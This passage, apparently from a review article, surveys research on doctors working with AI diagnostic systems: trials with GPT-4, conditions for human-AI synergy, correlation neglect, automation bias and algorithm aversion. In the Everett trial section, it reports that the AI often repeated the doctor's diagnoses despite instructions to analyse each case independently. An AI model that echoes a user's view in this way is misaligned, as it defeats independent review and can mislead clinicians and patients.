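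| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The first row gives medians and the others give averages. The AI alone had the highest score in every row, although its lead over doctors with AI could be due to chance in the second and third trials.

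In the first trial, half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, and the graders marked all of it. The estimated effect of access to GPT-4 was 2 points, with an interval of −4 to 8. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

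GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it, but the confidence interval is wide (2 to 30 points) because the model went through the six cases only three times. The model also had human help, since clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised the findings, and the researchers had refined the prompt (the instructions to the model). The doctors in the trial had no training in writing prompts.

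The second trial dealt with questions that may have no single right answer, such as what to do next about a lump in the lung. Doctors received each case in stages and could not change their earlier answers. Panels of experts had listed every reasonable point an answer could make, so a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail, as Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, an earlier version of the paper.

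Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it after statistical adjustment, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.2, and took about two minutes longer per case. Graders saw a risk of severe harm in 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it. These ratings hardly support the claim in *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), an announcement from one of the hospitals involved, that doctors with GPT-4 "made safer decisions".

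In the third trial, 27 doctors saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then gave the system the case and their answers, which they could revise afterwards. The system was designed to give its own diagnoses, then compare them with the doctor's and comment on where they agreed and disagreed.

The 75% for doctors without AI is the score of these 43 doctors before they saw the AI's opinion. No separate group worked without AI, so some of their improvement to 82% may come from looking at each case twice. After the doctors saw the AI's opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

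### Why the trials disagree

Chance could account for much of the disagreement among the three trials. The interval in the first trial extends to 8 points, so it includes both the 6.5-point gain in the second trial and the 6.8-point gain for doctors who answered first in the third trial. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists other possible reasons why the first two trials differ, including the task, the scoring and the way doctors interacted with the model.

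The weakest of these explanations is that GPT-4 helps with treatment but not with diagnosis. The treatment trial included some diagnostic questions, and the gain on those was 12.1 points, compared with 6.1 on decisions about treatment and tests. Everett and colleagues also found gains on the same six cases that Goh and colleagues had used.

Scoring probably explains more. In the treatment trial, doctors earned points for each reasonable suggestion and lost none for wrong ones. This favours long answers, which language models make easy to write. Adjusting for length reduced the gain from 6.5 points to 3.7. GPT-4 also led doctors without AI by only 8 points, compared with 18 in the first trial, so doctors using it needed only a modest improvement to match it.

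The third trial gives some reason to think that the tool and the training matter. The AI alone did about equally well on the diagnostic cases in both trials, with medians of 92% and 90%, yet doctors with AI did much better in the third. The facilitator had shown them how to paste in the whole case, and the customised system then gave a full opinion even if the doctor didn't know how to ask for one. But more of these doctors also used generative AI every week, about 39% compared with 16% of the doctors a year earlier. Nobody has randomly assigned doctors to the plain or the customised version, so the trials cannot separate the effect of the design from that of experience.

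Only the third trial varied whether the doctor or the AI gave an opinion first. The AI-first group scored 3 points higher overall, which could be due to chance, but 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. One reason may be that when the AI went second, it often repeated the doctor's diagnoses, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. When it had been given a doctor's three diagnoses, its own list included all three in 48% of the cases they sampled, compared with 3% of the time when it had not seen them.

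Liu and colleagues' health care meta-analysis also found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI finished and then handed over to the other.

### A stronger system for rare diseases

Newer models are much stronger than GPT-4. In *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), doctors lagged far behind a strong system even though it helped them a great deal. The system collects opinions from several language models and has learned how much weight to give each. It was more accurate than any single model tested, including GPT-5, a leading model of 2025. Twenty-three doctors from 10 hospitals then tried it on the records of 1,287 past patients, 371 of whom had a rare disease.

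The first step was to notice from the initial visit that a disease might be rare. Doctors alone noticed this in about 137 of the 371 patients, doctors with RareLens in about 211, and RareLens alone in about 291. Doctors raised almost no additional false alarms when they used RareLens.

The researchers also counted how often each group got a rare case right at every step, from this first suspicion through diagnosis and treatment to the likely course of the disease. RareLens alone did so in 21.3% of cases, doctors with RareLens in 10.0% and doctors alone in 0.8%. This test magnifies differences in accuracy. If the steps were independent, someone who was right 80% of the time at each of five steps would get 33% of cases entirely right, while someone who was right 60% of the time would get only 8%. But the order was the same after the first diagnosis, when the figures were 52.3%, 32.4% and 7.0%.

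The advice rarely misled doctors. At the first step, they corrected 49.8% of their wrong answers after seeing the advice and abandoned only 7.3% of their right ones. They did worse than the system mainly because they kept many wrong answers that it could have corrected. All of them had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have held on to their first ideas or distrusted advice that contradicted them, but the study did not test either explanation, or whether seeing the advice earlier would have helped.

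## What must be true for the pair to beat its better member?

When a human and an AI system disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them is right. The pair can beat its better member only if it resolves enough of these disagreements correctly. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) turns this idea into two conditions that a hospital can check by counting cases.

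### Counting who was right

Campagner and colleagues label each case with three digits, using 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The digits stand for the human's first opinion, the AI's answer, and the final decision, in that order. In a 101 case, the human was right, the AI was wrong, and the human rightly overruled it.

The table shows how often each of the eight possible patterns occurred in two of the seven medical studies analysed. In one, radiologists classified knee injuries on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI system. In the other, endoscopists used a real system to diagnose abnormal areas of the lower bowel from video clips. In both, the doctors gave an opinion, saw the AI's answer, then made a final decision.

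| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the decision | 947 | 6,464 |
| 101 | Human rightly overruled the AI | 202 | 954 |
| 010 | Human wrongly overruled the AI | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Human rightly switched to the AI's answer | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Human wrongly switched to the AI's answer | 21 | 540 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the decision was right | 1 | 245 |
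| 110 | Both were right, but the decision was wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the decision | 82 | 1,126 |
| | Total | 1,548 | 10,580 |

The two conditions compare good and bad outcomes of a disagreement, with P standing for the share of cases that follow a pattern:

- Human correction: P(101) > P(010). When the final decision sides with the human against the AI, the human is right more often than not.
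- Algorithmic correction: P(011) > P(100). When the final decision sides with the AI against the human, the AI is right more often than not.

Campagner and colleagues prove that these two conditions together are equivalent to synergy, provided that the final decision never departs from an answer on which the human and the AI agree. This assumption rules out the 001 and 110 patterns, so the final decision differs from the AI's answer only when the human overrules it. Overruling the AI gains a correct decision in every 101 case and loses one in every 010 case. The pair's accuracy minus the AI's is therefore P(101) − P(010). By the same reasoning, the pair's accuracy minus the human's is P(011) − P(100). Synergy means that both differences are positive.

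A pair that beats its better member also beats the other, so human correction is enough if the AI is better, and algorithmic correction is enough if the human is better.

In the knee study, the radiologists alone were right in 76% of cases, the AI in 80% and the pair in 77%. The radiologists rightly overruled the AI 202 times but wrongly overruled it 238 times, a net loss of 36 correct answers compared with the AI alone. They lost another 10 by changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed. Switching to the AI's answer corrected a mistake 46 times and introduced one 21 times, so the pair still did slightly better than the radiologists alone, which is augmentation, but it did not beat the AI, as synergy would require.

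Both conditions held in the colorectal study. The endoscopists were right 954 times and wrong 251 times when they overruled the AI, and right 827 times and wrong 540 times when they switched to its answer. The pair was right in 80% of cases, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI.

The same counts show how well each group could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. When the radiologists disagreed with the AI, they kept 91% of their right answers, but also 84% of their wrong ones. To meet the condition of human correction, they would have had to keep fewer than about 71% of the wrong ones. The endoscopists gave in to the AI far more often, but they were much better at choosing when to do so. They kept 64% of their right answers and only 23% of their wrong ones.

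### Three successes in seven studies

Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies: the colorectal study, one on spinal fractures in X-rays, and one on ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease. In all three, the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and human correction failed. This fits the earlier meta-analysis, in which pairs tended to beat both members only when the human was better than the AI.

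Campagner and colleagues report that in all four studies without synergy, doctors rejected right answers from the AI far more often than they accepted wrong ones, by 238 cases to 21 in the knee study. This suggests that the pairs failed because doctors overruled the AI too often. The researchers instead blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages doctors from correcting it. A better AI also makes it harder for doctors to improve on its answers, even if they behave exactly as before, because it leaves them fewer errors to catch and more right answers to overrule.

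The colitis study shows that a pair can beat its better member without using advice especially well. When the AI was right and the doctors were wrong, the doctors rejected its answer 345 times and accepted it only 174 times. The pair still beat the AI because the doctors rightly overruled it 494 times. The pair also beat the doctors alone, by about 1.5 percentage points, partly because the doctors switched to a right answer from the AI 174 times and to a wrong one only 141 times. The rest of the gain came from cases where the doctors and the AI first agreed and the doctors then changed their answer, which they did rightly 52 times and wrongly 15 times.

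The spinal study had the largest gain, about 9 points, but only 288 decisions. In 10 of them, the doctor's first opinion and the AI's answer were both wrong but the doctor's final answer was right, so the AI cannot have supplied it. Doctors in all seven studies looked at each case twice, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. When final decisions depart from answers the doctor and the AI shared, synergy requires P(101) − P(010) and P(011) − P(100) each to be larger than P(110) − P(001), the net loss from those departures.

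A hospital can learn from these conditions what to count, but not how to get doctors to overrule the AI at the right times. To count these things, it needs the correct answer to each case and a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's answer.

### Why confidence cannot settle every disagreement

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule like following the more confident member or averaging the two members' probabilities is a safe way to settle a disagreement, even if those probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The following example, with invented figures, shows how such rules can fail.

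| Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Patients | Sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 10 | 4 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Of the 100 patients the doctor gives a 90% chance of being sick, 90 are sick, and of the 20 the doctor gives a 20% chance, 4 are. The same is true of the AI. If each calls a patient sick when the probability is above 50%, each is right for 106 of the 120 patients.

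Now suppose the hospital averages the two probabilities. The average is 55% for the 20 patients the doctor and the AI disagree about, so the hospital calls them all sick. All 20 are healthy, and the total falls to 96. Following the more confident member leads to the same 20 errors, because 90% is further from 50% than 20% is.

Calibration is measured over all the cases to which a member gives a certain probability, so that probability can still be wrong for the cases where the other member disagrees. In the example, the doctor's 90% is correct on average but badly wrong when the AI gives 20%. A hospital that knew this could call every patient in dispute healthy, and would classify 116 patients correctly. The same rule would do badly in a hospital where most patients in dispute were sick.

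Peng and colleagues show that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. If the rule must never do worse than the *less* accurate member in any setting, it must essentially always follow the same member, so it cannot produce synergy. Knowing which member is more accurate overall helps even less, because it is only a reason to follow that member every time.

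The exception is when a calibrated member gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, because that member is right whatever the other one thinks. A hospital could let the AI decide unless the doctor is certain that the AI is wrong, as in a broken-leg case. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the doctor's errors may fall in just the cases where the AI disagrees.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but the pair can still succeed. Averaging may work well in a particular hospital, and a doctor who re-examines the patient after a disagreement is using more information than the two probabilities. Peng and colleagues describe two conditions under which other methods of combining opinions work. One is that the members make their errors independently. The other is that someone has learned from past cases how the two behave together, which is also how deferral rules work.

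We cannot assume that people and models err independently. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives how their errors must be related for a combination to beat either alone. Across several sets of real forecasting questions, current models did not meet these conditions by default, and prompts designed to make them err in different places from people had little effect.

### When the AI repeats what the doctor already knows

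One reason people and AI make the same errors is that they rely on the same facts. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how much this matters. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who do not. After one flag, the probability of disease is only 6.5%, too low to justify treatment, because healthy patients are so common that most flags are false alarms. If both flag the same patient using independent evidence, the probability rises to 83%, which is high enough to justify treatment.

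Now suppose both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray. The second flag adds nothing, so the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes it as independent confirmation will believe the probability is 83% and may treat a patient who is very likely healthy. This mistake is called correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it rests partly on facts one has already counted.

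Amin and colleagues show that the benefit of giving someone an AI prediction equals the value of its new information minus the loss from misusing it. The value is how much a perfect user would improve with the prediction, and the loss is how far the actual user falls short of that improvement. A perfect user is never worse off with the prediction, because they can ignore it, but a real user is worse off whenever the loss exceeds the value.

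To see when this happens, they model a person who has to estimate a number. The person and the AI each have some facts from a large pool, and all the facts are equally informative. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's facts that the person already has. If the AI uses 30 facts and the person has 20 of them, λ is two-thirds. The person gives the AI's estimate the right weight for its accuracy but assumes that all of the AI's facts are new.

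Precision measures how informative an estimate is, and grows with the number of facts behind it. Let h be the precision of the person's information, a that of the AI's, and p that of what everybody knew beforehand. The average squared error is 1/(p + h) for the person alone and 1/(p + a) for the AI alone. For the person with the AI, it is

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a.

The first term is the error if the two sources were independent, and the second is the error added by the overlap. The table gives the results when p and h are both 1 and the overlap is two-thirds.

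| AI's precision | Error of person alone | Error of AI alone | Error of person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.510 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 |

The weak AI in the first row makes the person slightly less accurate. It provides some new information, and a perfect user would reduce the error to 0.494, but double counting adds more error than this information removes. With the AI in the second row, which is as precise as the person, the pair beats both members. With the AI in the third row, the person does better than alone, but not as well as the AI alone.

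How the best arrangement changes as AI improves depends on the overlap:

- If the overlap is below one-half, even a weak AI helps. The pair is best until the AI passes a certain precision, after which the AI alone is best.
- If the overlap is somewhat higher, the three stages in the table follow one another. The person alone is best at first, then the pair, then the AI alone. In this example, the changes come at precisions of about 0.67 and 1.11.
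- If the overlap is higher still, above 0.75 in this example, the pair is never best. The person should decide alone until the AI becomes more precise, and then the AI should.

In each of these cases, the AI alone eventually outperforms the pair if it keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. Amin and colleagues call automation "inevitable" under these conditions. The pair falls behind because people misuse the AI's predictions. A perfect user would always improve on the AI's performance. In the third row of the table, such a user would reduce the error to 0.415, just below the 0.417 of the AI alone.

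However, the AI may never reach the point where it should decide alone. In the model, the AI improves by using more of the facts it has access to, and it may run out of them before that point if much of what matters is visible only to the doctor. The model also assumes that the overlap in a given field stays about the same as AI improves, because a better system draws both familiar and unfamiliar facts from the same sources. A new sensor, or a hospital's decision to give the AI its doctors' notes, would change the overlap.

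Amin and colleagues suggest teaching people about the overlap, or training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) tried a version of the second idea in *COMPLLLM*. They trained a language model to read a text, such as a radiology report, alongside an existing recommendation, such as another model's risk score from the X-ray. They rewarded the language model for pointing out findings in the report that would improve on a decision based on the score alone. In controlled studies, its output improved the decisions of people and of other language models. But the human study was on content moderation, and the evidence from medicine includes only interviews with two doctors about how useful the findings were.

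### What radiologists did with AI predictions

The most detailed evidence on double counting comes from an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023). In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from a pool of 324. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 system that estimates the probability of various conditions from the image alone.

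Each radiologist worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray and the AI's probabilities, the X-ray and the patient's history, and all three together. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some assessed the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could compare a radiologist's opinion before and after seeing its prediction. Most of the findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

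CheXpert alone had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' opinions reached an AUC of 0.88, so those opinions evidently contained information that CheXpert's predictions lacked. When the radiologists saw the predictions, the average gap between their opinions and CheXpert's predictions shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%.

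The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when they were close to zero, meaning the AI was confident the patient did not have the condition. When the predictions were in the uncertain middle range, radiologists did worse with them than without them. They also did worse with the AI if they had been confident on their own that a condition was absent.

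Under-reliance alone cannot explain this harm, because a radiologist who gives sound advice too little weight still moves part of the way towards the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared several models of how the radiologists combined the evidence. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's 0.26, where a perfect user would give each a weight of 1. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

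This second error can push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose that 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and estimates a 60% chance of disease, and the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is above the 20% average, the radiologist takes it as further evidence of disease and becomes more worried. But if the AI usually gives about 60% for shadows like this one, its 30% is a reason to be less worried.

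The researchers estimate that the radiologists faced this situation in 22.5% of assessments, where the AI made them less accurate. In another 25.1%, treating the AI's evidence as independent implied a change in the right direction that was not too large, and the AI made them more accurate. This analysis depends on a statistical estimate of what a perfect user would have believed, and the researchers had not preregistered their method of comparing the models. The finding that uncertain predictions did harm is more secure because it comes directly from the experiment.

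Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction for each case to decide whether the AI alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist with the AI should read it. The radiologist with the AI was rarely the best choice. For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung, radiologists should read about half of the cases if a missed diagnosis is harmful enough, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI.

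This conclusion applies to radiologists as they behaved in the experiment. They had seen 50 example predictions beforehand but had not worked with the system for long, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether training would help. CheXpert is also much simpler than current AI and did not have the patient's history. A newer system that reads the history would be more accurate, but it would also use more of the same information as the radiologist, so double counting could become a bigger problem.

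Under-reliance may depend less on the kind of system. In another experiment, from *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the AI gave a recommendation in words rather than a probability. People again moved towards the advice but still gave some weight to their own first opinion, even though the AI was often more accurate.

### Two errors that can partly cancel

Double counting gives the AI's evidence too much weight and distrust gives it too little, so a doctor who makes both errors may do better than one who only double counts. For instance, a doctor is right to ignore a prediction that only repeats what he or she already knows.

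*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) adds trust to the model of overlapping information and finds that the best level of trust depends on the AI's capability and how much the information overlaps. Training that persuades doctors to trust an accurate system without teaching them what it has already taken into account could therefore make their decisions worse.

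Bennouna tested the model on ChatBench, a collection of records of people answering test questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbots raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the chatbots' information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, was so much stronger than its users that it would have done better alone. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, the pair was on the borderline of beating its better member. If people had trusted GPT-4o the right amount, their accuracy would have risen by only about 2.6 more points, and doing the same with Llama would have added almost nothing.

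### What synergy is evidence of

A hospital that finds synergy in a trial still has to decide what the result justifies. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) approaches this through reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The paper treats the doctor, the AI and the procedure for combining their opinions as one process. On this view, a patient has good reason to accept the diagnosis if that process is reliable for that kind of case.

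On this view, past synergy is evidence that the process is reliable, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If an AI system never made a mistake, no pair could beat it, yet a doctor who always followed it would be perfectly reliable. If a doctor is right 40% of the time on a difficult diagnostic task, an AI system 45% and the pair 50%, the pair has achieved synergy, but half of its diagnoses are wrong. A pair that beats both its members on average can also do worse than one of them for some group of patients, and a small gain may not be worth the extra time it takes.

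Researchers can measure synergy only once they know the right answers, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to follow the AI for a current patient. Synergy may also disappear when the developer updates the AI or doctors change how they use it. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want hospitals to consider other evidence as well, such as tests on new groups of patients, staff training, and monitoring after each update. They do not say exactly how much each kind of evidence should count, because they think this depends on the setting, so two regulators could accept the same trial results and still disagree about whether the pair is reliable enough to use.

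## Why do people follow wrong predictions and overrule right ones?

A doctor who disagrees with an AI system can make two kinds of mistake. Automation bias is following the system's output when it is wrong, even though the doctor would have been right without it. Under-reliance is rejecting or discounting the output when it is right. Psychologists call a persistent reluctance to use such outputs algorithm aversion.

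People can easily reduce either error by making more of the other. Suppose a doctor and an AI system disagree about 100 patients, and the AI is right about 70 of them. A doctor who defers to the AI in half of these cases, chosen at random, will wrongly reject its answer about 35 times and wrongly accept it about 15 times. If a course persuades the doctor to defer in 80% of the cases, wrong rejections fall to 14 but wrong acceptances rise to 24. A warning about the AI's mistakes would have the opposite effect. To reduce both errors, the doctor has to get better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

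### Experiments with false advice

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings on breast images. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had invented the product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

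| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The last row is based on only five people, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

These gaps probably overstate automation bias, because they compare accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, with no unaided readings as a baseline. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, for instance, then right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40, and only the 40-point drop would be automation bias.

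*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did include unaided reading. Ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The researchers chose many cases that the AI got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed. On those cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from about 10 of the 14 to between 5 and 6. With the AI, readers overlooked cancers that they could find without it, which is automation bias in the strict sense.

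The AI's 14 false alarms did no such harm. The readers' specificity on those cases rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading without the AI. The AI put three prompts on it, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and only two readers then marked anything. The low scores may have reassured the others.

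Less experienced readers are more likely to follow an AI's false alarm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 7 of 30 readings with the AI, compared with 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. An expert can examine the spot that a false alarm marks and dismiss it, but when the AI misses a cancer, it marks nothing to examine, which may be why 14 years of experience did so little to protect the screening readers.

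Language models can mislead doctors too. Qazi, Ali and colleagues planned a randomised trial of this in *Trust or Verify?* (2025) and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The trial's 44 physicians, who practised in Pakistan and had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

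Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with an interval of 8.3 to 19.7. Both averages include the three cases with sound advice, so if the errors lowered scores only on the cases where they appeared, the unadjusted loss on those cases was about 23 points. But this trial again compared bad advice with good and had no unaided group, so a physician who would have missed a diagnosis alone could score below the control group even without automation bias. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated study of 223 health professionals did have an unaided baseline, and wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below it.

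Experimenters plant far more errors than a usable product would make, so these results cannot show how often automation bias harms patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test would probably not detect a doctor who deferred to the chatbot only in the few cases where it was wrong.

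### Why people stop checking

One explanation is that people search less when a machine has already searched. Taib and colleagues tracked eye movements and found that on the cancers the AI had missed, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. That drop is only about 6%, but with the AI they missed nearly half of these cancers that they had found alone. Some readers probably looked at the right spot but dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. Another eye-tracking study, announced by RSNA (2025), found that AI improved cancer detection and led radiologists to spend more of their attention on suspicious areas. The two findings are compatible if AI draws attention towards whatever it marks, and so away from what it misses.

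Anchoring, the tendency of a first answer to pull later ones towards it, may also play a part. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents changed their ratings after seeing an AI system's output. Some said the AI had flagged a finding they had overlooked, and about as many said they simply trusted it more than their own first judgement. When residents changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI, which, unlike a second look at the image, gave them no new evidence.

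People also defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. If a machine is rarely wrong, checking it rarely seems worth the effort. A radiologist who has stopped looking closely at scans the AI hasn't marked could go months without a visible mistake. Dratsch's radiologists had more reason to be suspicious than users of a good product would, because they received wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases.

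Fear of blame can lead people to follow a prediction or to overrule it. A doctor who rejects an AI warning can be blamed if the patient turns out to be ill, because the warning is on record. But research that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey cite in their work on algorithm aversion found that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person.

### Why people abandon a better forecaster

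*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people turn against a machine after seeing it make mistakes. In the first experiment, 361 people used application data to predict past business students' percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model with the same data was off by 22 percentiles on average, and the participants by 27. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how accurate they were, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

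The participants who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it. The same thing happened in a task about airline passengers, where the model made about half as much error as people did. It also happened when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts instead of the participant's own. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even these people tended to choose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference could be due to chance in one of the four comparisons.

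People lose more confidence in a model after seeing its mistakes than they lose in themselves after seeing their own. In the first experiment, seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it from 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. Participants who saw their own, larger errors lost only about 0.2 points of confidence in themselves, a drop that could be due to chance. Earlier writers had suggested that people demand perfect forecasts from machines, or believe that a human, unlike a formula, will learn from a mistake. These experiments show that people become averse to the model after seeing it make errors, but they do not establish which of those beliefs explains the aversion.

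Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and let them revise their guesses. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to be averse to the algorithm's advice.

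The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst's participants also tended to favour the model, or were indifferent, until they saw it make some. People's choices also depend on whose judgment the algorithm is compared with. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone's past results, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

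People can also prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still use it too little. In another experiment, participants received advice from an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates. They would have done best to adopt this advice almost entirely, but they moved only 34% of the way toward it. Seventy American national security professionals moved even less. They gave little weight to advice from any source, and with algorithmic advice they forecast less accurately than 301 members of the public. The accuracy comparison covers only three forecasts, and the advice on one was badly wrong. Still, it suggests that the experience that protects doctors from false alarms may also make them ignore good advice.

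Later work has examined when people prefer AI and when they prefer humans. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, found a modest preference for AI (an effect of 0.27) where people thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales as an example of such a task. When either condition was missing, people preferred humans (−0.50). Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average (−0.21), though this depended heavily on the context. Medicine often calls for personal treatment, so patients may well resist AI even when they think it is accurate. But these studies measure preference, and preferring a human is an error only if the AI would have done better.

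### A clot detector in daily use

Both errors can occur in ordinary hospital work, where they are hard to tell apart from good judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists in one large hospital system read for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Between 2019 and 2022, eight sites introduced an AI tool that moves a scan up the queue and displays an orange alert when it detects a clot. The period with AI includes about 63,000 of the scans and 187 of the radiologists.

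The radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% when it flagged one. A radiologist who is never wrong could produce almost the same figures, so the gap need not reflect distrust of alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and that a tool catches 85 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the other 900. The perfect radiologist would agree with 85 of the 103 flags, or 83%, and with 882 of the 897 all-clears, or 98%. Because clots are uncommon, a flag is more likely to be wrong than an all-clear is. The radiologist Nina Kottler makes the same point in Orenstein's *Getting Along With AI* (2025) and advises more physician oversight of positive results when a disease is rare.

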